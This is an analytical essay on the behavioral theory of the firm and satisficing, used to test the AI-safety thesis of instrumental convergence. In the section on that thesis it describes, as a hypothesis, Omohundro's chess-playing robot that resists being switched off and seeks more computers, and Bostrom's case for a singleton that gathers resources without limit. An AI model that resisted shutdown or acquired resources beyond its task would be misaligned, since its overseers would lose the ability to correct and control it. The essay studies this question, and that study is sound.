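# Organizations as satisficing coalitions: the behavioral theory of the firm and the limits of resource acquisition

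## The maximizing firm, its critics and the question of unlimited acquisition

The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March set out the behavioral theory of the firm, an account of how businesses make decisions, in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. Economists at the time mostly treated a business as if it were one person who always found the most profitable course of action. Cyert and March treated it as a coalition of managers, workers, owners, suppliers, customers and others whose participation keeps it going but who want different things from it. On their account, a firm looks for results that are good enough, deals with its conflicting goals one after another, and tends to collect more resources than it needs to hold the coalition together. Much of this rests on the work of Herbert Simon, their colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology,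 who used the term "bounded rationality" for reasoned choice under limits of knowledge, attention and computing power.

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on the book, counts it among the most influential management books and finds that its ideas are used in economics, political science and sociology. The theory also bears on a question that Cyert and March did not take up. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a capable system with almost any goal will have reason to gather resources and will keep gathering them. Firms are capable and have goals, but if Cyert and March described them correctly, many stop gathering resources once they have enough.

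### The textbook firm

In the standard theory of the 1950s, a firm is a single decision maker that knows every option, knows what each would cost and bring in, and picks the most profitable one. Economists call this decision maker a maximizer, meaning that it takes the best available option by one measure.

If a firm can sell q units at a price of 100 − q each, and each unit costs 20 to make, its profit is (100 − q)q − 20q, or 80q − q². Profit peaks at 1,600, when the firm sells 40 units at a price of 60. At 39 or 41 units, it would earn 1,599. The textbook firm therefore makes 40 units, and an economist who knows the demand and the cost can predict this without visiting the firm.

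That convenience explains much of the theory's appeal. If the unit cost rises from 20 to 30, the same arithmetic gives a new output of 35 and a new price of 65, and such comparisons were most of what economists wanted from a theory of the firm. The assumptions look stranger from inside a business. A firm that has only sold 25 units does not know what price it would get for 40. Its sales manager may want more stock in the warehouse while its accountant wants less, and the firm has no agreed stock level until one of them wins the argument or they strike a deal. Augier (2013), in *Behavioral theory of the firm*, a history of the project and its reception, describes Cyert and March's aim as fairly modest on this point. They wanted a theory for studying how firms decide, and replacing the one economists used to compare market outcomes was not their main aim.

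### The Carnegie group

Simon came to the subject through public administration. His *Administrative Behavior* (1947) argued that no administrator can know all the alternatives or foresee all the consequences, and that organizations work partly by narrowing what each member has to decide. He later used the term "satisficing" for how people choose under these limits. They search until an option meets a set standard, then take it without looking for the best.

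The group formed at a new business school. According to Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, the president of the Carnegie Institute, Robert Doherty, wanted a business education that broke with the engineering tradition and was based on research. He hired the economist George Leland Bach as the first dean, and Bach looked for economists who could apply theory to real situations. The Ford Foundation, which had made "the better understanding of man" one of its program areas, supplied much of the money. The school was small and few of its early members shared a discipline, so most collaborations crossed disciplines more or less by necessity.

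Two books came out of this. In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon, with the help of Harold Guetzkow, tried to survey everything that political science, sociology, economics and psychology had found out about organizations. Its recurring idea is that people use simplified models to deal with problems too complicated for them, and that the structure of organizations reflects this. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* grew out of a series of papers and began as an attempt to build better models of pricing in markets with few sellers. A one-page publishing agreement of 1958 set a deadline of 1960, but the book took until 1963 to finish, with the work of several graduate students. The two books share most of their ideas, but conflict of interest, which gets about a chapter in *Organizations*, is central to the later book, as is the surplus that Cyert and March called organizational slack.

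The group was committed to explaining how firms actually set prices, divide up budgets and choose investments. Cyert and March described firms' behavior rather than prescribing it. In their account, a firm's goals come out of bargaining that never quite ends, so nobody should expect those goals to be consistent. Most decisions follow standard operating procedures, the rules of thumb that worked well enough last time.

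The group disagreed about maximizing. Carnegie also employed John Muth, whose theory of rational expectations assumes that people forecast far better than Simon thought they could. Oliver Williamson, a student on the Cyert and March project, concluded in his dissertation that managers do maximize, but in their own interest. He thought profit maximization was a safe assumption only where competition is strong. Later researchers took up some parts of Cyert and March's theory more than others. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) credits Cyert and March with challenging the picture of the firm as a single actor, and quotes a 2020 review that found later work had largely neglected conflict in decision-making. The evidence is therefore likely to be firmer on how firms search and set targets than on how their factions bargain.

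### Three claims inside instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain means, such as resources and survival, are useful to agents with very different final goals, and that such agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed an early version. In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Nobody has given it a wish to survive or to own anything, but it resists being switched off because it could then play no more chess, and it tries to get more computers because they would let it play better. Omohundro thought the same would apply to almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual formulation.

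Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, says that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and infers from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes claims about what would help agents, what they will do, and how far they will go. Applied to resources, this gives three claims that need separate support.

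Resources are useful for most goals. Money, for example, helps both a person who wants to restore a cathedral and one who wants to open a casino.

The conclusion that agents will pursue resources does not follow directly, because an agent may have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the others to one. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would serve many of his purposes, but he would not rob the bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

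The claim that agents will pursue resources without limit means there is no level at which they would stop of their own accord. Most people want a salary, and very few want unlimited resources. Bostrom defends a version of the claim for a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals, which he calls a singleton. He argues that with mature technology, such an agent could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything it valued. By building one spacecraft able to copy itself, it could eventually reach a large part of the universe. Acquiring more would then take so little extra effort that even a slight benefit would be reason enough to do it.

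Bostrom attaches conditions that matter for firms. He writes that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may find that doing so isn't worth the effort, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. Thorstad's strongest claim concerns pursuit to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, which is slightly different from the claim about limits. An agent could do that much damage before reaching its limit, so showing that a limit exists does not show that it is low enough to be harmless. Other theorists have tried to derive such tendencies mathematically. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that rational choice favors some kinds of action even when an agent's desires are picked at random.

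### Why firms make a test

Human behavior is poor evidence for or against the thesis of unlimited acquisition, since evolution may have produced both greed and contentment in people. People do accumulate wealth far beyond their needs, but Bostrom himself attributes much of this to status, mates, friends and influence, which humans care about as evolved social animals. An artificial mind need not care about any of them.

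A firm has no evolved drives such as hunger or envy. It has goals at least in the thin sense that people set targets in its name and act on them, and it holds property, signs contracts and can outlive its founders. Supporters of instrumental convergence have listed corporations among the agents to which their reasoning applies. Economists have therefore spent a century watching many thousands of non-biological agents pursue goals.

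The evidence from firms is hard to interpret, though, because a firm's members are organisms whose desires affect what it does. A chief executive may buy up rivals because he wants to run something bigger, and a manager may go home at five once the quarter's target is safe because she likes to rest. A firm's growth, or its failure to grow, may reflect how organizations pursue goals or simply what the people inside it are like.

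Omohundro argued that economic competition pushes agents to behave like perfect maximizers, because rivals find and exploit every inconsistency. He also remarked that collectives are often irrational because their parts, though each rational, conflict with one another, which is close to how Cyert and March saw the firm. If the competitive pressure he described were quick and thorough, the Carnegie researchers should have found firms much closer to the textbook maximizer than they did. Omohundro acknowledged that competition pushes agents to fix only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, but he thought that a machine able to redesign itself would remove the others too.

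### The argument in four premises

Put together, the theory of the firm and the thesis about resources suggest an argument against unbounded acquisition:

1. Firms are agents that pursue goals and are not organisms.
2. Firms satisfice.
3. Satisficing halts the acquisition of resources.
4. What holds for firms holds for other non-biological agents, including artificial ones.

If all four premises are true, non-biological agents do not in general acquire resources without limit. The first three alone would refute the claim that every capable goal-pursuer does so. But Bostrom claims only that a wide range of agents would, and one kind of exception is weak evidence against that, so the argument against him depends on the fourth premise.

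Cyert and March did not make this argument, and nobody appears to have drawn it from their book in print, although people who discuss corporations and AI online occasionally mention satisficing. The closest published argument is in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay by the researcher Katja Grace for AI Impacts. Grace takes a standard argument that AI will probably destroy humanity, replaces the AI systems with corporations, and observes that the result still sounds plausible, because corporations are goal-directed, their goals differ from humanity's, and they have abilities that no individual has. Yet few people expect corporations to end the world. Grace suggests that this is perhaps because they consist of humans who can rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. If so, the original argument should mention those features and show that AI lacks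 them.

An important difference between Grace's essay and the four premises is that Grace accepts that corporations seek power and attributes safety to other people's ability to keep the problem under control. The argument doesn't require firms to be satisfied with enough, so a reader could accept it and still think that each firm would take whatever it could get.

The comparison between firms and AI has drawn replies that bear on the fourth premise. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, opens *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* with the common idea that corporations are already superintelligent agents with their own aims (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, grants corporations superhuman ability only on tasks that divide easily among many people. On other tasks, it rates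 them between below-human and high human ability. If so, a firm may stop short of unlimited acquisition partly because it plans no better than its planners, and a better planner would not have that limit. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a direct answer to Grace, argues that the comparison should use the most powerful organizations, and that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. That is a fair objection to relying heavily on a study of, say, how a department store sets its prices.

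### Maximizers can stop and satisficers can grow

The third premise seems plausible partly because "maximizer" sounds like something that never has enough and "satisficer" like something that does. The example firm shows that neither impression is reliable. It is a perfect maximizer, and it stops at 40 units. It could make 80 and break even, but every unit past the fortieth lowers its profit, so it has no reason to grow.

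A maximizing firm stops expanding because the price falls as its output rises, until one more unit brings in less than it costs. If the price stayed at 100 however much the firm sold, and each unit cost 20, every unit would add 80 to profit and there would be no best size. Textbooks avoid this result by assuming that the price falls or that the cost of each further unit rises. The firm's goal is the same in both cases, and only its circumstances differ. Bostrom's singleton resembles the firm with the fixed price, since its costs of expansion keep dropping and no rival opposes it. Real firms face costs and rivals, and Bostrom does not predict endless expansion under those conditions. A firm that stays small is therefore not evidence for the third premise until we know whether it stopped because it had reached its target or because growing further was not profitable.

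If the example firm instead satisfices with a profit target of 1,200, it will accept any output from 20 to 60 units. Its choice depends on where its managers start looking. If they start with large outputs and work down, they settle on 60. The firm then sells at a price of 40, makes a profit of 1,200, and spends 1,200 on production, where the maximizer spends 800. It makes less profit than the maximizer but uses 50 percent more inputs, so whether it has acquired more depends on whether one counts profit or inputs.

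The third premise depends on a difference between the two firms that appears when a second, identical market opens. The maximizer enters at once, because that doubles its profit to 3,200. The satisficing firm already meets its target of 1,200, so it has no reason to look. But if its managers raise the target above 1,600, no output in the first market can meet it, and the firm has the same reason as the maximizer to enter the second.

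## Satisficing and the point at which search stops

Simon published the model behind satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), eight years before Cyert and March's book on firms. He wanted to replace the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one whose information and computing power a real organism could have. The paper contains neither "satisficing" nor "bounded rationality", the terms that later became famous. Simon introduced the first in another paper a year later, and *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) traces the second to a 1957 book.

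### A payoff with two values

Simon's 1955 model has the same basic elements as the theories he was criticizing. A chooser faces a set of alternatives, such as the moves open to a chess player, and normally considers only some of them. Each alternative can lead to one or more outcomes, and each outcome has a payoff. In the standard theory, choosers rank every outcome on a single scale, work out how likely each alternative is to produce each outcome, and take the alternative with the highest expected payoff. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations in situations of any complexity.

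Simon's main simplification was to let the payoff take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Choosers identify some satisfactory outcomes and look for an alternative that can lead only to those. They examine alternatives one at a time and take the first that passes, so they never have to compare two satisfactory alternatives. If nothing passes, they can search more widely or lower the standard.

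Simon thought that chess players often choose moves this way in the middle and end of a game. A player looks ahead for positions that are clearly won, then tries to find a move that leads to one of them whatever the opponent replies. Simon estimated that a middle-game sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations (roughly 30 legal moves a turn). He tried the procedure on two middle-game positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. This was a rough test, and the saving depends on the game. Players who recognized few winning positions as won would have to look much further ahead to judge a move. But the reduction in search is so large that a person could still use the procedure on positions where it worked far worse, whereas no one could search every variation.

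The two-valued rule rejects any alternative that has even one unsatisfactory possible outcome, however unlikely. Simon (1953), an earlier draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, also lists looser rules. One accepts an alternative if its average payoff reaches a set level. Another appears to accept an alternative if its chance of falling short is small enough. Anyone who can spend resources on reducing risk would have to keep spending under the two-valued rule until no risk remained, but could stop under the last rule once the risk was low.

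### What the house seller wants

Simon's other example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. One objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon gave two answers, which describe rather different sellers.

One answer is that the seller never chooses between the two prices. Offers come one at a time, and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She would like $25,000, but she takes $16,000 because she doesn't know whether a better offer is coming. The other answer is that two values may approximate fairly well a finer scale on which each extra dollar is worth much less than the one before. A seller who needs $15,000 for her next house and has little use for the rest loses almost nothing by treating the two prices as equal.

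Both sellers follow the same rule, so one sale would not show how they differ. The difference would show if a second buyer offered $25,000 before the papers were signed. The first seller would eagerly accept, and the second would hardly care. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of some sixty years of research, report that Simon later thought "best so far" summed up his idea better than "good enough". "Best so far" fits the first seller, who has stopped looking but still wants more. The claim that satisficing halts the acquisition of resources requires people and firms to be like the second seller.

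### The example firm

The example firm earns a profit of (80 − q)q from selling q units, and with a profit target of 1,200 it accepts any output from 20 to 60. For any target T up to the maximum profit of 1,600, the acceptable outputs are those within √(1,600 − T) of 40, the output that maximizes profit. A target of 1,500, about 94 percent of the maximum, therefore allows any output from 30 to 50. Because profit changes slowly near its peak, managers who set this target may still run a firm up to a quarter smaller or larger than one that maximizes profit.

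The output managers settle on depends on the order in which they try alternatives. Managers who make 10 units earn 700. If they raise output by five units at a time, they earn 975 at 15 units and stop at 20, where they earn 1,200. Managers who make 70 units also earn 700, and if they cut output by five units at a time, they stop at 60. The two firms face the same demand, costs and target, but one ends up producing three times as much as the other. Managers who start at 25 units already earn 1,375 and have no reason to try anything else.

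The satisficing model is hard to use for prediction. Simon acknowledged that when several chess moves lead to a forced win, we cannot easily say which one a player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which players examine them. The outcome of a house sale is easier to predict because the buyers arrive in a definite order. Firms are mostly closer to the chess player, so an economist who wanted to predict the size of a satisficing firm would need to know its history and which changes its managers tend to think of first.

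A firm can also seek a satisfactory profit while maximizing something else. The economist William Baumol proposed in 1959 that the managers of large firms try to maximize sales revenue, subject to earning enough profit to keep shareholders content. In the example, revenue is (100 − q)q, which peaks at 2,500 when q is 50. Profit is then 1,500, so if shareholders want at least 1,200, the managers choose 50. If shareholders wanted 1,575, the managers would cut output to 45, the largest output that earns that profit.

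| Output | Price | Revenue | Cost of production | Profit | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | Satisficing managers who grow from a small start |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 | Managers who maximize profit |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Managers who maximize revenue and need a profit of 1,200 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | Satisficing managers who shrink from a large start |

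Managers who are satisfied with a profit of 1,200 may spend anything from 400 to 1,200 on production, so knowing that they are satisfied is little help in predicting how many resources the firm uses. Baumol's managers might even expand where a profit maximizer would not. They earn 300 more than shareholders require and would willingly lose up to 300 in a new market to increase sales.

### Is satisficing just maximizing with search costs?

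Many economists have thought that satisficing adds nothing to the standard theory. They point out that searching for something better takes time and money, so an option that seems merely good enough may be the best one once those costs are counted. If so, a firm that stops searching at that option is still maximizing, but realistically takes into account how hard it is to do better.

Simon gave an early version of the argument in an appendix to the 1955 paper. In his example, a house seller sets an acceptance price each day and sells as soon as an offer exceeds it. If she knows the probability of each offer on every future day, and there is a last day on which she is certain to sell, she can calculate the best acceptance prices by working backward. Each day's price should equal what she can expect to get if she does not sell that day.

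Suppose that a seller receives one offer each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell within three days. (The numbers are invented, as Simon gave only the algebra.) On the third day she takes whatever comes, which on average is $15,000, so on the second day she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of the second day's offers will exceed that, and those average $17,500, so before seeing that day's offer she can expect (17,500 + 15,000)/2, or $16,250. That is her acceptance price for the first day. If she had ten days, she would start at about $18,500. She takes the first offer that meets a standard, as a satisficer does, and she also maximizes the expected price.

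Search became a standard topic in economics after Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) treated it as a purchase like any other. In his simplest example, half of the sellers of some good ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. The lowest price she finds averages $2.25 after two visits and about $2.13 after three, so each extra visit saves half as much as the one before. Stigler's rule is to search until the cost of one more visit equals the expected saving. If a visit takes ten cents' worth of her time, she should make three visits to buy one unit and six to buy ten.

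In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) accepted the mathematics and pointed out that he had shown the equivalence before Stigler did, but he denied that the mathematics describes how people choose. To maximize in Stigler's way, choosers must estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that was already too complicated for them. The house seller can use an acceptance price by checking whether an offer exceeds it, but to calculate the best acceptance price she needs almost complete knowledge of future offers. Simon expected a real seller to start high and adjust her price as offers came in until somebody met it, without calculating any probabilities.

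Stigler conceded that a buyer entering a wholly new market will not know how much prices vary and so cannot know how much search is rational. He presumed that such buyers estimate the variation as they search, and he left the details to others. But a buyer who does this has to decide how many quotes to collect before she trusts her estimate, and that is another search with unknown costs and returns. The objection to Simon is therefore fairly strong for a company that buys the same coal every year and much weaker for one launching a new product.

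Artinger and colleagues divide the research along similar lines. When choosers know the options and the probabilities, they can calculate the best choice, and a satisficing rule can at best match it. When nobody can list everything that might happen, the best choice cannot be calculated, and simple rules sometimes beat elaborate ones. In one of their examples, marketing managers assume that customers are lost if they have bought nothing for a set number of days. Two researchers set out to show that a statistical model would predict purchases better, but the managers' rule did as well or better on data from three industries. This example concerns prediction rather than search, but it counts against treating every simple standard as a crude version of a better calculation.

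Satisficing is hard to distinguish from optimal search in experiments. In one experiment the review describes, participants worked out each option's value from a set of positive and negative numbers. They moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when they found one above a certain value, as both Simon's model and many models of optimal search predict. Other experiments in the review found that people who get enough practice come close to the optimal stopping rule. Simon also thought that choosers who adjust their standards to experience might, in the long run, choose as well as someone who had counted the costs of search correctly.

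Both sides agree that people hold out for more when search gets easier, which is the most important point for the limits on acquisition. Suppose the house seller has no deadline but each day of waiting costs her $500. Her best acceptance price is then about $16,800, and it would be about $19,700 if waiting cost her only $5 a day. Simon's seller makes no such calculation, but Simon also expected people to raise their standards when they find satisfactory options easily. On either account, where a firm stops looking depends partly on how good it is at looking, so a firm that became much better at finding opportunities would probably stop at a different point.

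### When acquisition stops too

A stopping rule ends one search, but it ends acquisition only if the standard applies to the total that someone has acquired, and often it does not. Artinger and colleagues mention a study of property developers who build office towers and malls, and who go ahead with a project if it promises at least a certain percentage return within two or three years. These developers satisfice, because they aren't looking for the most profitable project, but their rule doesn't limit how many projects they take on. They can keep building indefinitely as long as new projects meet the required return and they can raise the money.

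Taxi drivers behave differently. When the same researchers tested two maximizing models and four satisficing rules against drivers' records, satisficing rules best predicted when the vast majority of drivers ended their shifts. These drivers went home after a fixed number of hours or once they had earned a fixed amount. A driver with an income target stops working when he reaches it, even if there are still passengers on the street, but he starts again from zero the next day.

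The clearest case in this literature of acquisition that stops is an imaginary one, the simple organism looking for food in Simon's 1956 paper "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", which introduced the word "satisficing". Franks (1994), in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*, describes the example in detail and suggests that it makes Simon one of the first behavioral ecologists.

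The organism lives on a flat network of paths and needs only food. Heaps of food, each enough for one meal, lie at random on a few of the points where paths meet. The organism can see a few moves ahead. It wanders at random until it sees food, then goes to it and eats. If a meal supplies more energy than the organism uses in finding and eating one, it rests in the spare time.

Let p be the share of points that have food, d the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves ahead that the organism can see, and H the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves. Each move brings about d^v new points into view, and the chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power d^v. Since the organism may need v moves to reach food that it has seen, it has to see some within H − v moves. The probability that it starves before its next meal is therefore

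Q = (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v)

Simon supposed that one point in 10,000 has food, that ten paths lead on from each point, that the organism sees three moves ahead, and that H − v is 100. Each move then reveals 1,000 new points, with a chance of about 9.5 percent that at least one has food. Over 100 moves, the chance of seeing no food is about 1 in 22,000. Franks gives the rounder figure of 1 in 10,000. If H − v rises by a third, to 133, the chance falls below 1 in 100,000. If the organism instead sees four moves ahead, the chance falls to about 1 in 10⁴³. An organism that wandered blindly would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding a meal in 100 moves.

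On average, Simon's organism sees food after ten or eleven moves, but it could survive a hundred without seeing any. It has a great deal of spare time, which it spends resting because more food would not benefit it. It does not know the shortest route to food and does not need to. Simon concluded that such a creature wants only "a path that will permit satisfaction at some specified level of all its needs".

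The organism stops because Simon gave it a single need that one meal satisfies, a store of fixed size, and no rivals for the food. The 1 in 22,000 risk of starving applies to every meal, so over 22,000 meals the organism has about a 63 percent chance of starving. By Simon's formula, a store one third larger would cut the risk per meal to about 1 in 600,000. An organism that could enlarge its store and cared about long-term survival would have a good reason to do so, and might not stop. Simon's organism cannot enlarge its store, and its rule covers only the next meal.

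Most firms can save, borrow, build warehouses and buy suppliers, and most have rivals. Franks places the organism in the simplest of four kinds of environment, with one creature and nothing to learn, and suggests that real companies operate in the most complicated kind, where the surroundings change both on their own and in response to the competitors. A firm's managers and owners also decide how much profit is enough and can change their minds, whereas the organism's body determines how much food is enough.

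## How aspiration levels move and what falling short sets off

The satisficing firm in the earlier examples kept its original profit target. Real managers revise their targets, and whether a satisficing firm ever stops acquiring resources depends largely on how they revise them. Cyert and March used "aspiration level" to mean the result that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes for a given goal. Simon had taken the idea from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin, whose research showed that aspirations rise and fall with experience.

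### A rule for revising targets

Cyert and March proposed that a firm's new aspiration is a weighted sum of its last aspiration, its own last result and the last results of comparable firms:

Aₜ = a × Aₜ₋₁ + b × Eₜ₋₁ + c × Cₜ₋₁

Here A is the aspiration, E is the firm's own result, C is the average result of comparable firms (its peers), and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Managers revise their aspiration slowly if a is large, and pay close attention to their peers if c is large.

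Suppose managers give weights of 0.5 to their last target, 0.3 to the firm's last result and 0.2 to its peers' last result. The firm earns 110 every year, its peers earn 120, and the first target is 100. The next year's target is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.2 × 120, or 107. The table shows the targets for later years, alongside those of managers who ignore their peers and weight their last target and last result equally.

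| Year | Firm's result | Target with peers | Target without peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 107 | 105 |
| 3 | 110 | 110.5 | 107.5 |
| 4 | 110 | 112.3 | 108.8 |
| 5 | 110 | 113.1 | 109.4 |
| Eventually | 110 | 114 | 110 |

The firm that watches its peers beats its target for two years. In the third it falls short, although its business hasn't changed, and it stays dissatisfied from then on. The target A stops moving at 114, where A = 0.5A + 33 + 24. In general it settles at (bE + cC)/(b + c), the average of the firm's own result E and its peers' result C, weighted by b and c. The weight on the previous target affects only how quickly the target settles.

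The managers who ignore their peers end up with a target of 110, which the firm meets, so they stop searching. A firm that does better than its peers can also stop searching. If it earned 120 and they earned 110, its target would settle at 116, below its earnings.

The firm without peers can stop searching only because its earnings are steady. If its profit fell by 5 every year, its target would lag behind, and the firm would eventually miss it by 10 each year. If its profit rose by 5 every year, it would eventually beat its target by 10 each year, even if it earned far less than it could. A firm whose results vary at random around a constant average falls short in about half of all years, and its managers search each time. If they keep the improvements they find, the average rises and the target follows. A firm with variable results could therefore keep improving for a long time without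 comparing itself with other firms.

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, estimated how fast targets move in a study of factory expansion by Japanese shipbuilders. They treated a target based on a firm's own results as a weighted average of its previous target and its latest result. The weight on the previous target that best fitted the data was 0.1 for return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' stake) and 0.3 for return on assets, so managers apparently set each year's target close to the previous year's return.

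Suppose a shipbuilder's return on equity drops from 10 percent to 4 percent and stays there. The firm first misses its 10 percent target by 6 points. The next year's target is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6 percent, so the firm misses it by only 0.6 points. Managers who adjust this quickly are dissatisfied for about a year. They would get used to a windfall just as fast, because after a rise from 4 to 10 percent their next target would be 9.4 percent.

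### How peers can raise everyone's targets

Comparison with peers can keep one firm dissatisfied, but that alone does not make a whole industry's targets rise forever. Suppose two firms watch each other, one earning 110 and the other 120, with the same weights as before. The weaker firm's target settles at 114. If its managers search until they earn exactly that, the target moves to 116.4, and they search again. They stop when they catch up at 120. The stronger firm has been satisfied throughout, so neither firm's target rises above 120.

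Improvements often come in lumps, though, and a new production line is unlikely to add exactly the 4 that a firm was missing. Suppose each search adds 15. The weaker firm goes from 110 to 125 and overtakes its rival, whose target settles at 122, more than the 120 it earns. The rival searches and reaches 135. That moves the first firm's target to 129, so it searches and reaches 140. The rival's target is now 137, so it searches again and reaches 150. Each firm only wants a result between its own and its rival's, but after four searches both earn 30 more, and they will carry on as long as each can find improvements big enough to overtake the other.

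Goals about rank have the same effect even when no firm overtakes another. If every firm wants to be in the top half of its industry, about half of them will always be dissatisfied.

A firm that has outperformed its whole industry may pick new peers. Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, in *Self-Assessment Versus Self-Improvement Motives*, give the example of the German publisher Axel Springer, which had higher digital revenues than other European newspaper and magazine publishers and so had little to learn from them. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, went to Silicon Valley to learn from Facebook and Google.

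Firms vary a good deal in how strongly they react to their peers. Audia and Greve found that shipbuilders' expansion had no clear relation to how they compared with other shipbuilders. They suggest that yards differ so much that managers see their own as unique, whereas radio stations are more alike and respond strongly to one another. Blettner and colleagues combined 99 studies of firms that compare themselves with others, counting changes of many kinds, from new products to new plants. Firms changed more the further they had fallen behind similar firms, with a correlation of about 0.10. The correlation was essentially zero for firms that had fallen behind the best in the industry, perhaps because managers stop comparing themselves with firms they cannot hope to match.

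This counts against the simplest version of the ratchet, in which one very successful company raises the targets of every company below it. It fits better with firms chasing others slightly ahead of them. Gains could still spread through an industry that way, but more slowly, and they might not reach firms that are far behind.

### Do moving targets lead to the best choice?

Simon conjectured that adjustable standards might lead to the best choice in the long run. If that holds for firms, a satisficing firm would eventually stop acquiring resources at the same point as a maximizing firm, and satisficing would limit its acquisition only until then.

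Adjusting its target does not always lead a firm to a better result. The example firm earns 1,375 when it makes 25 units. If its managers consider only their own results, their target settles at 1,375, and they don't look for better options nearby, so they never discover that they could earn 1,600 by making 40 units.

A firm can get the missing information from its peers. Suppose a firm in an identical market in another city earns 1,600. With the weights above, the example firm's target settles at 1,465. Its managers raise output by five units at a time. At 30 units they earn 1,500, but the target then rises to 1,540, so they go on to 35. There they earn 1,575, but the target is by now 1,585, so they go on to 40. They have reached the maximizer's output without calculating it, and spending on production has risen from 500 to 800.

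A firm that made 55 units would also earn 1,375. If its managers followed the same rule but tried smaller outputs, they would cut production to 40 units and spending from 1,100 to 800. Comparison with a successful peer raises profit in both cases but resource use in only one.

In *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025) analyze a model in which something very like Simon's conjecture holds. Many people in one firm, such as product managers, each choose one of a very large number of alternatives, which have payoffs between 0 and 1. In every period, each payoff has a probability q of changing to a new random value, so q measures how turbulent the business is. People whose last payoff was satisfactory stay with their alternative, and the others switch to one picked at random. Search has no fee, but anyone who switches gives up their current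 payoff.

If everyone uses the same fixed standard, the best one is 1/(1 + √q), where q is the probability that a payoff changes, and the average payoff then equals the standard. The best standard is about 0.91 when payoffs change 1 percent of the time, but 0.67 when they change 25 percent of the time, because a long search for something excellent is wasted if it soon stops being excellent. Setting this standard requires knowing q, but Denrell and colleagues show that if everyone aims to do at least as well as the average, the long-run average payoff is also 1/(1 + √q), whatever q is. People below the average try something else, which raises the average, and some who were above it then fall below. This continues until changes in payoffs lower the average as fast as searching raises it.

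Aiming higher lowers the average payoff. By their formula, if everyone aims for 1.5 times the average and payoffs change 1 percent of the time, the average payoff is about 0.66, because people keep abandoning good alternatives. If everyone aims for twice the average, it is 0.5, the same as if they picked at random and never searched.

The results for rank matter most for the limits on acquisition. When payoffs change 1 percent of the time, the best goal is to do better than about 9 percent of one's colleagues, and this modest goal also gives an average of 0.91. People with very modest goals can together come close to the maximum if each person's goal depends on how the others are doing. Improvement has a limit in this model only because no payoff can exceed 1. The model also describes individuals inside a firm, and firms competing for the same customers could not all improve at once as easily.

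### What managers do when they miss a target

Cyert and March called the search that follows a shortfall problemistic search. In their account, managers look for new courses of action because they have a problem, seldom out of curiosity or ambition. They start near the symptom and near what the firm already does. If sales are down, they assume the cause lies in selling and adjust the price or the advertising. If that fails, they look at other departments, less familiar options and parts of the firm too weak to defend themselves. They stop when the firm meets its target again.

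A shortfall can also end because managers lower the target. Managers don't usually start by looking at options like buying a rival or building a plant, so a firm may have to stay dissatisfied for a while before they consider one. If they revise their target as quickly as the shipbuilders did, they could get used to the lower result first. This reasoning suggests that slow-moving targets lead to more drastic action than fast-moving ones.

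A company that misses its profit target may search for a solution and end up selling a division or laying people off rather than acquiring resources. Cyert and March treat these as solutions like any other.

Firms do not always search first among the technologies they already know. In data on pharmaceutical companies around the world, Keil, Syrigos and colleagues (2023) found that when firms missed their primary goal, they were more likely to search far from those technologies. Drug companies may exhaust the nearby options quickly, or their managers may skip them.

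### Radio stations, shipyards and takeovers

The theory was widely accepted for thirty years with little evidence behind it, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where the organization theorist Henrich Greve teaches. In 1993, while examining data on radio stations' market shares and format changes that he had gathered for an unrelated dissertation, Greve realized he could use them to test the theory. A station that changes format, say from country music to news, may lose its listeners without attracting new ones.

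His 1998 article found that stations became more likely to take this risk as their performance fell. Audia and Greve report that this held both above and below the aspiration level, but that the effect was weaker below it. As the theory predicts, very successful stations were less likely to change than fairly successful ones. But further declines in performance affected already failing stations less than one would expect if dissatisfaction drives search.

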